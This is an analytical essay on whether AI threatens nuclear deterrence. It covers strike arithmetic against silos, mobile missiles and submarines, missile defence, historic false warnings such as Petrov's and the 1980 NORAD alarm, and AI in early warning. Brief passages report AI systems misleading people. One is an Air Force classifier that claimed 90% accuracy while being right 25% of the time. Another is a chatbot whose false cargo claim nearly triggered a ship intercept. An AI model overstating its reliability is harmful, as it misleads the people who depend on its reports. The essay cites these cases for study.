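An attacker can destroy a silo by setting off an explosion close enough to crush it. Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of its warheads land. If a warhead destroys the silo whenever it lands within a lethal radius *R* of it, and nothing malfunctions, a standard approximation for its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

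Lieber and Press estimate in the International Security brief that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. In the formula, this increase requires *R*/CEP to rise about fivefold, which happens if warheads land five times closer to their targets. Achieving the same increase with a bigger explosion would require a warhead about 120 times as powerful, because *R* grows only with roughly the cube root of explosive yield. Better guidance also allows an attacker to destroy some targets with low-yield nuclear weapons, or even conventional ones.

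A defender can reduce *R* by building a stronger silo. In an example from Leitenberg (2026), an American missile of moderate accuracy and yield might be a real threat to a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not to one built for 2,000. By a rough calculation, the stronger silo cuts *R* by about half, too little to offset a fivefold gain in accuracy.

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a recent analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, simulates an American strike on China's missile silos with submarine-launched warheads. Its model is based on one by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who tested in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. The CSIS analysis takes the accuracy of the warheads and the hardness of the silos from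 earlier studies. It predicts that none of China's present silo-based missiles would survive, and that no more than two or three would survive even if China fills its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. CSIS expects China to have 350 new silos by the 2030s. If the United States aimed two warheads at each, and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of success, an average of 3.5 missiles would survive (0.1 × 0.1 × 350). The attack would use 700 warheads. The United States has about 1,770 deployed, and if it held back half of them for Russia, as CSIS assumes, the 700 would have to come from the remaining 885. CSIS concludes that a counterforce attack on China would use too many warheads.

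The calculation also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. China could launch them first, although CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites and doubts that the country can yet do this reliably. The model is unclear about how many missiles carry warheads. The text gives two or three survivors for fully armed silo fields, but a note to the chart assumes that only half of the missiles carry warheads in peacetime.

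AI adds little to the threat to silos, because their positions are no secret. Private researchers found China's new ones in commercial satellite pictures.

### Missiles on roads

A road-mobile missile survives if the attacker does not know where it will be when the warhead lands. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examines this problem for the DF-31, a Chinese missile whose launcher can use ordinary roads. A warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher driving at, for example, 60 kilometres an hour could move anywhere within 14 kilometres of its starting point, and the attacker would need several warheads to cover the area. Li assumed a force of twenty such missiles and found that the United States could destroy them all if it knew where they were at the start. The hard part is finding and tracking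 them. When the time since the last sighting doubles, the area the attacker must cover quadruples.

Satellite cameras cannot do this alone, because darkness and cloud let them see the ground only about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Radar works at night and in any weather but has been very expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, in which 21 radar satellites could image a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. MacDonald (2021), in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated satellite constellations together with the attacks they would guide. In the simulations, tracking mobile launchers took at least 50 satellites,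 at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. However, Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such satellites survey the ground at about a hundredth of the rate of those in the 2007 study. Matching the coverage rate of one of the older $1 billion satellites would therefore take about a hundred of them, costing $0.5 billion to $1 billion. A large constellation would also have a satellite overhead more often, and an enemy could not disable it by destroying a few satellites. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

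AI matters most at the next stage, picking a few launchers out of an enormous number of images. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who appeared on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described this as in many ways a proven use of AI. The United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training. Software might shrink the area to search, and therefore the area to bomb, by orders of magnitude.

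The software may also overstate its own accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. This was reported in 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current systems. But an opponent can still save its best deceptions for wartime, so that nobody can train the software on them beforehand.

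Many of these deceptions are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels or build decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked like a common lorry, at a time when hundreds of thousands of similar lorries were on Soviet roads. Researchers have found that changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel it, and that the same changes often fool other classifiers. AI can also help the hider, for example by generating fake radio traffic for large numbers of decoy transmitters. Li doubted that American radar could keep track of Chinese launchers if China took relatively simple countermeasures. MacDonald thought it unlikely that present or future radar satellites would meaningfully undermine mobile missiles.

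The CSIS model is less reassuring for China. Its mobile launchers fare very badly in a peacetime attack because they sit in known garrisons. If they are on high alert when the United States attacks in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These figures use detection probabilities from Wu's study and assume that American sensors keep improving. They show what would happen if the United States were good at finding launchers, but they are not independent evidence that it would be.

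Sensors that cannot follow launchers on the road could still raise the risk of war. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may be able to see its rival's launchers preparing to leave their garrisons. If the state believes that war is imminent, it then has a reason to strike before the launchers disperse.

### Submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern missile submarines make very little noise and shipping is making the ocean louder. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear-powered submarines have so much trouble detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

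Some writers have suggested that radar satellites could spot the waves a submarine makes at the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving fast at shallow depth raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

AI could help more in finding submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (August 2026), Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, offered a real improvement, and that improvement was incremental. Sanchez concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. In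 *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Stefanick points out that a country can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect its submarines. Winter-Levy says that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Other studies are more pessimistic. The Australian study *Transparent Oceans?* (ANU National Security College, 2020) warns in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". The South China Morning Post reported on Chinese research in which an AI system directing a hunt could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. That system relies partly on sonar buoys dropped from helicopters, so the result seems to apply to searching a limited area once the submarine's rough position is known. The German broadcaster DW cautioned that news of such studies serves psychological warfare.

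How well missile submarines can survive depends a good deal on which country operates them. According to the International Security brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. China has a similar problem today. CSIS describes China's Type 094 submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than their American and Russian counterparts, and says China keeps one of its six on patrol at a time. In a crisis, the submarines would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. Sanchez's reassuring conclusion applies only to forces that are already survivable, which China's may not be.

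### The arithmetic of destroying every launcher

An attacker that can destroy most of a rival's weapons may still face devastating retaliation. Suppose the attacker destroys each of the rival's *n* launchers with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is *pⁿ*.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
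|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Technology that puts a state with ten launchers at serious risk of losing its ability to retaliate would therefore still leave a state with 100 almost certain to retaliate. An attacker facing fewer targets can also devote more sensors and warheads to each, which raises *p*. This supports Lieber and Press's view that weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle most to keep their forces secure.

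In practice, the survival of one launcher is linked to the survival of the others, because one flaw in the defender's camouflage might expose them all and one good deception might save them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker's tracking works, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 99 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the defender fools the tracking and the probability falls to 9 per cent. The overall chance of destroying any one launcher is still 90 per cent, and ten out of 100 still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all 100 is about 33 per cent, compared with 0.003 per cent if each launcher's survival were independent.

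Models that treat each launcher separately can therefore make a disarming strike look much less feasible than it is. The attacker's gamble is also worse in one respect, because there is a one-in-ten chance that about 91 launchers survive. A defender can guard against shared flaws by keeping different types of forces, since a mistake that exposes every truck is unlikely to also expose the submarines.

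It is partly a political question how many of a state's nuclear weapons must survive a first strike to deter an attacker. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every year he modelled, and infers that its standard for effective deterrence is very low. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) calls this reliance on "first strike uncertainty". The idea is that an attacker will be deterred if it has enough doubt that its strike would succeed completely. It is hard to know how reliable this is, because peace may mean only that no one wanted to attack.

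### Missile defence

Missile defence matters most when combined with a first strike, which leaves fewer missiles to stop. In the CSIS high-alert case, fewer than 30 Chinese warheads survive, few enough that advocates of better American missile defences hope to intercept them.

The current US homeland defence system fires interceptors from the ground at warheads in space. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, puts the chance that one interceptor works at 58 per cent, so the defence has to fire four at each missile to have a 97 per cent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.42⁴). This calculation assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, but a decoy that diverts one would probably divert the other three. The United States has spent over $400 billion on missile defence since 1957 without producing a proven, reliable defence against intercontinental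 missiles, according to a report summarised by Asia Times.

President Trump's Golden Dome programme, ordered in January 2025, would add interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, ideally before the missiles release warheads and decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* how many interceptors this would take. At any moment most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth, so the constellation would have to be far larger than the number needed within reach of a launch.

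An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it has to fly before the missile burns out. Stein and colleagues assume that China's silo-based missiles burn for about 190 seconds. If the defence needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 160 seconds to fly. At 4 kilometres per second, its reach is 640 kilometres. Against a missile that burned out in 100 seconds, its reach would be only 280 kilometres. The area an interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so the defence would need about five times as many interceptors to cover the same area.

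Stein and colleagues find that the United States would need at least several thousand interceptors to counter missiles from China's silo fields on the most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands on less optimistic ones. These numbers would put only one interceptor within range of each missile. About a fifth of the interceptors would also fail or fall out of orbit every year. China or Russia could respond with faster-burning missiles, cheap unarmed rockets that use up interceptors, or attacks on the satellites.

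A faster and more automated system would need fewer interceptors. Stein and colleagues consider one that releases them within 15 seconds, but this would leave almost no time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

Some new weapons make missile defence harder and so protect deterrence. Fetter and Sankaran argue that hypersonic gliders have this effect. The gliders fly at altitudes of 40 to 50 kilometres, and the interceptors that the United States uses to defend large areas cannot engage anything below 100 kilometres.

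### The dispute over AI and mutual assured destruction

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive AI. An attacker would have to find the hidden submarines and trucks, destroy them almost simultaneously along with the silos, and stop any weapons that survived, all without a rehearsal. Attacking command networks would not be much easier. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit even if better sensors located them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber attack was the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, control and communications, perhaps by delaying retaliation, but also the hardest to assess. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

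pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a long analysis on the publishing platform Substack, argues that AI could make a disarming strike technically feasible in the mid-2030s. The necessary technologies are mostly known but too expensive or too slow to deploy, and AI-assisted research might change that. Only the United States or China could plausibly attempt it.

In pimpale's most feasible scenario, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and all but a few submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a reply. The submarines at sea and any other surviving forces could still retaliate, so the plan depends on missile defence. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors, enough for only 11 missiles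 if it fires four at each. In pimpale's scenario, AI makes it affordable to deploy thousands of them, plus about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The attacker would need two to five years to achieve all this after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that defenders will have time to respond to each advance, though Lalwani concedes that a very fast take-off in AI could change the answer. pimpale assumes that the leading country can develop new countermeasures faster than its rival. pimpale's timetable for software already looks cautious. It puts AI's independent completion of multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

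The attacker would still have to build, test and launch 100,000 interceptors, and Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace. A constellation of that size would be hard to hide, though the attacker might disguise its purpose. A suspicious rival could send more submarines to sea and more trucks onto the roads. This takes far less time than building a missile shield and would remove the conditions that make a peacetime strike attractive. The forecast describes a real possibility, but it requires a large lead in AI, very fast industrial production and a defender that stays at a low level of alert throughout.

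### Acting on the fear of a first strike

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their warning that AI could cause arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and force dangerously short response times. Governments plan years ahead for what a rival might be able to do, and they know less about the rival's sensors than the rival does.

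In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that threats to China's retaliatory force might strongly pressure China to expand that force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. Concern about the force's survival may partly explain China's new silos and the early-warning system it is developing, though CSIS notes that experts have proposed other motives for the silos, such as seeking great-power status. False confidence is dangerous too. Li worried that leaders who believed the nuclear competition favoured their side would refuse to compromise in a crisis.

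A larger arsenal makes it more likely that some of it will survive, as the table above shows. But a rival may see the additional missiles as a threat to its own forces and add more weapons in response. The policy that Lieber and Press recommend has this problem. They acknowledge that better American counterforce weapons could trigger arms races, but think arms racing is nearly inevitable anyway.

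Launch on warning would save China's silo-based missiles from the strike that CSIS modeled. But leaders would have to decide within minutes whether to launch, based on sensor data alone, so a false alarm could start a war. The policy would also strengthen the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

Other responses are safer. CSIS suggests that the United States could defend its missile bases with short-range interceptors. These could not protect American cities, so they would not weaken China's ability to retaliate. Fetter and Sankaran favour replacing the few large satellites that carry warnings and orders with hundreds of small ones. An enemy could not quickly destroy so many, so leaders would have less reason to launch before losing contact with their forces.

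## The record of false warnings and how people read them

A government that plans to launch before enemy missiles land depends on its warning system and on the people who interpret its warnings. American and Russian systems have both given false warnings of nuclear attack. These incidents are the best available evidence of how officers and leaders respond to such warnings.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

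The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, uses two kinds of sensor to detect a missile attack. Satellites look for the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then look for the missiles themselves. In the Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) considered this pairing a critical design feature because officers can check one kind of sensor against the other.

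On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because test data had got into the live computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. According to a separate National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD took eight minutes to reach an assessment. The sensors had detected no attack. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate $16 million facility, but its commander acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

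At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts.

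The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check its communication lines. The message had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending. Three days later, while they were trying to find the fault, it produced another false warning and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and added a display of everything it sent.

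One of these alarms may have come close to reaching President Carter. In his memoir, Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defence secretary, writes that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning. The caller said that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and in a second call Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. He knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he believed that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

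The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this episode to November 1979, and Gates's account supports that date by blaming exercise tapes. But the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June 1980 better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and came from a fault that turned zeros into twos. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, so he may have combined the two events.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

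Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Soviet radars could not confirm it until any missiles rose above the horizon, perhaps a quarter of an hour after launch. Petrov reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

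Petrov later said he doubted the warning because nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and because the military had rushed the system into service. He was partly lucky that he could reason this way, since the warning would have been more believable if the reflections had looked like a hundred missiles. It also came at a bad time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because much of the story comes from his own interviews and other officers would also have had to accept the warning before a launch.

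On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly the first shot of an attack meant to blind Russia's radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch. If the attack had been real, he would have had ten minutes at most to respond. The operators tracked the rocket until they saw that it was heading away from Russia. Their radar had worked correctly. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Accounts differ on how seriously Yeltsin and his advisers took the warning.

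### RYAN, a computer model of the danger of attack

Governments also look for signs of an attack weeks or months ahead. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for evidence that the West was preparing a surprise attack. They called it RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad noted how many lights were on in government buildings at night and whether blood banks were building up supplies.

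The Soviets used a computer model in Moscow to help judge the danger of an American attack. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The Soviets regarded 60 as safe and 40 as dangerously weak, because they thought the United States might attack if its lead became large enough. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

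Nobody could test whether a score of 45 meant an attack was likely, because no similar attack had ever happened. The reports from abroad were unreliable too. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming information because Moscow asked for it. Moscow could then treat their reports as confirmation of its fears. Historians disagree about how much RYAN influenced Soviet leaders, but RYAN does show how an elaborate calculation can make a government's existing suspicions look like independent evidence. AI could do the same with far more data.

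### How much an alarm should count

How seriously an officer should take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and produces one false alarm per 1,000 days on average. If the chance of an attack on a given day is *p*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm on that day is real as

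0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is one in a million in ordinary times, a million days would bring about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real. If *p* is one in a thousand in a crisis, real and false alarms would be about equally common. The table also shows the effect of cutting the false alarm rate tenfold.

| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is real, with one false alarm per 1,000 days | Alarm is real, with one false alarm per 10,000 days |
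|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| One in a thousand | 50% | 91% |

An officer who dismisses every alarm will almost always be right in ordinary times but would be wrong half the time in the crisis. Leaders are right to trust the better system more, but its remaining errors are harder to catch. With one false alarm about every 27 years, many officers would never see one in their careers, and in a crisis they would know that an alarm is usually real.

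Better warning systems can still improve safety. In the example, cutting false alarms tenfold reduces the risk of a mistaken launch unless leaders become more than ten times as likely to launch in response to a false alarm. That could happen if they almost always waited before and now plan to launch on warning.

A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose a radar as accurate as the first system should have detected the attack by now but has not. If the two systems err independently, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Officers reasoned in much the same way in June 1980. In 1983 Petrov had to report before any radar could confirm or rule out an attack.

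The rate of false alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 meetings between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days, at which duty officers assessed possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers. GAO lists five because it includes the alarm of 6 June. Real missiles caused one of these alarms, but the Soviet Union was firing them for training. No alarm had ever led to the final stage, a conference that includes the president.

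The calculation also uses a constant false alarm rate. In a real crisis the rate would probably rise, because both sides would be moving forces and holding exercises that look like preparations for war.

### How AI could improve warning

Better software could ease the trade-off that Schelling described, by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, describes several ways in which AI might help:

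- It could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than human analysts, and find connections they would miss.
- It could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches.
- It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks.
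- It could notice unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

Some of these methods might have helped with past false alarms. A system that had learned how sunlight reflects off clouds might have prevented the 1983 alarm. In 1995, software could have matched the radar track with Norway's notice, if someone had entered the notice into the system. NORAD needed only ordinary checks on outgoing messages to fix the 1980 failure. AI could also rule out false alarms sooner. This may be its most valuable contribution, because it could give leaders more time to look for other evidence.

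### How AI could mislead

AI systems learn from examples, but nobody has examples of a large nuclear missile attack. Developers can train a system on missile tests and simulations, but a real attack may look different, so a system that performs almost perfectly for years could still fail in its first serious crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

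The 1979 alarm shows a further problem with simulations. The data on the screens came from a simulated Soviet attack, so a program trained on similar simulations to recognise attacks might well have judged it real. Nobody can be sure, either, that the training data includes every rare natural event that could cause a false alarm. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, though staff quickly understood the mistake.

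An AI system may also give no understandable reason for its conclusion. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led early Pentagon AI projects, agrees that AI could improve early warning, but he worries more about errors that pass from one system to another and about automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments. He also judged language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since he wrote this in September 2025, but better models do not solve another problem he raises, which is that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI shaped the analysis they receive.

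Past false alarms often contained clues that something was wrong. In June 1980 the command posts' displays disagreed, and the posts could compare the data from NORAD with data directly from some of the sensors. If one AI system combined all the data into a single assessment, officers might lose these clues, and the sensors would no longer provide fully independent checks. Designers could avoid this by keeping the original data visible and at least one source of warning separate from the AI.

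An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how AI can hide the weakness of a report. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's story, which was based on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

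Biddle writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is possible, but both governments would have had many chances to stop between boarding a ship and nuclear war. The incident is better evidence that a false claim can spread quickly once it looks like ordinary intelligence. People caught the error, but they had much more time than they would have after a missile warning.

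### Leaders with too much information

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that accurate information can also contribute to a disaster. They think AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike, by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them. Leaders, they argue, already struggle to grasp what nuclear war would mean. In one of the article's examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of an attack.

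Slovic and Lin emphasise "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Urgent goals such as saving troops can also lead people to neglect distant consequences such as famine. Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States could win on the ground. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and without further American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent in the first group and 27.6 per cent in the second, though the death toll was 20 times higher.

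Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share who supported one of the strikes rose to 40 per cent. Slovic and Lin conclude that the deadlier option made 100,000 deaths look acceptable by comparison. If they are right, the list of options that an AI system or a military staff presents could influence a leader even when every figure is correct.

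The first result is good evidence that people respond weakly to the size of a death toll when they see only one. The fall to 5.1 per cent is harder to interpret, because anyone willing to use a nuclear weapon would choose the strike that killed fewer people. The participants were ordinary adults considering an imaginary war that involved no incoming missiles or AI. The experiment supports Slovic and Lin's claim about human judgement, but it does not test whether large amounts of AI-generated information would make that judgement worse.

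### Fragile systems or working safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irrevocable step after the electronics failed. Both men considered it prudent for SAC to start its bombers' engines, because this protected the aircraft and an attack would have required many further decisions. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, similarly told the president that "human safeguards" would prevent disaster, although he also called the situation very serious.

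Others were less reassured. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, secretly complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for failures of organisation. He points out that an alarm might have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought that planning to launch while under attack had weakened the requirement to confirm that an attack was real. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American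 alert and start their own, and a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that came after false data. The officers were good at recognising the errors, but some confusion followed while they looked for the cause. A cyber intruder could create such confusion deliberately.

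The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether people would catch such an error again under worse conditions, and the record is too small to settle this. If each of the four best-known alarms (1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995) had had a one-in-ten chance of causing a launch, the chance of getting through all four safely would have been about 66 per cent (0.9 to the power of four). If the chance of a launch had been one in two each time, it would still have been about 6 per cent. These four safe outcomes therefore rule out only a very high chance of disaster per alarm. Most of the alarms also happened when few people expected war. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 too, but they remained virtually unknown for many years.

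The known errors had different causes, so fixing one did not prevent the next. In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its earlier false reports, but that false reports continued. This supports the view that some false alarms are inevitable. It also suggests that people can handle many of them, since none led to a launch.

Nearly all the detailed records come from the United States and Russia, and the American ones are much fuller because Congress investigated and the government later declassified documents. The other seven nuclear-armed states have no comparable public record. Some of them may have even less time to check a warning, since a missile could fly between India and Pakistan in a few minutes, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Outsiders have little evidence of how Chinese officers would treat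 an alarm.

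## What nuclear-armed states have built and promised

Governments are now replacing the systems that officers used when they caught past false alarms, and are adding AI to some of the replacements. Outsiders know much more about the United States, which publishes budgets and testimony, than about Israel or North Korea, about which most claims are inferred. Claims about AI in nuclear command often mix equipment in service with plans and rumours.

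### The United States

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the United States would spend $79 billion over ten years modernising its nuclear command, communication and early-warning systems, out of $946 billion for all its nuclear forces. The money will pay to replace satellites, command aircraft and communication links, some of them decades old. The estimate does not show how much will go to AI.

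Strategic Command, which would carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons, told Congress in 2025 that it intends to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts this with the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI, and concludes that the integration of AI into NC3 is gaining momentum. The testimony is better evidence of intentions than of deployment, because the command said it needed more data scientists and described AI in the nuclear systems as something still to be adopted.

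The uses that Mishra and Reiner list are mostly modest. Rule-based programs identify a missile launch from sensor data, calculate the missile's path and pass the result to people to check. Other software predicts equipment failures, translates or helps train operators. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously kept in separate systems. This helps operators assess threats faster, though a combined picture can also hide the disagreements between sensors that exposed earlier false alarms. Planners have traditionally preferred software whose reasoning they can check and that always gives the same output for the same input, a standard that language models do not meet.

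Scharre and Depp, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), published in June 2026, reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as defending NC3 against hackers, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The other main change the paper describes is that China has now publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons, a step Scharre and Depp had called for in 2024.

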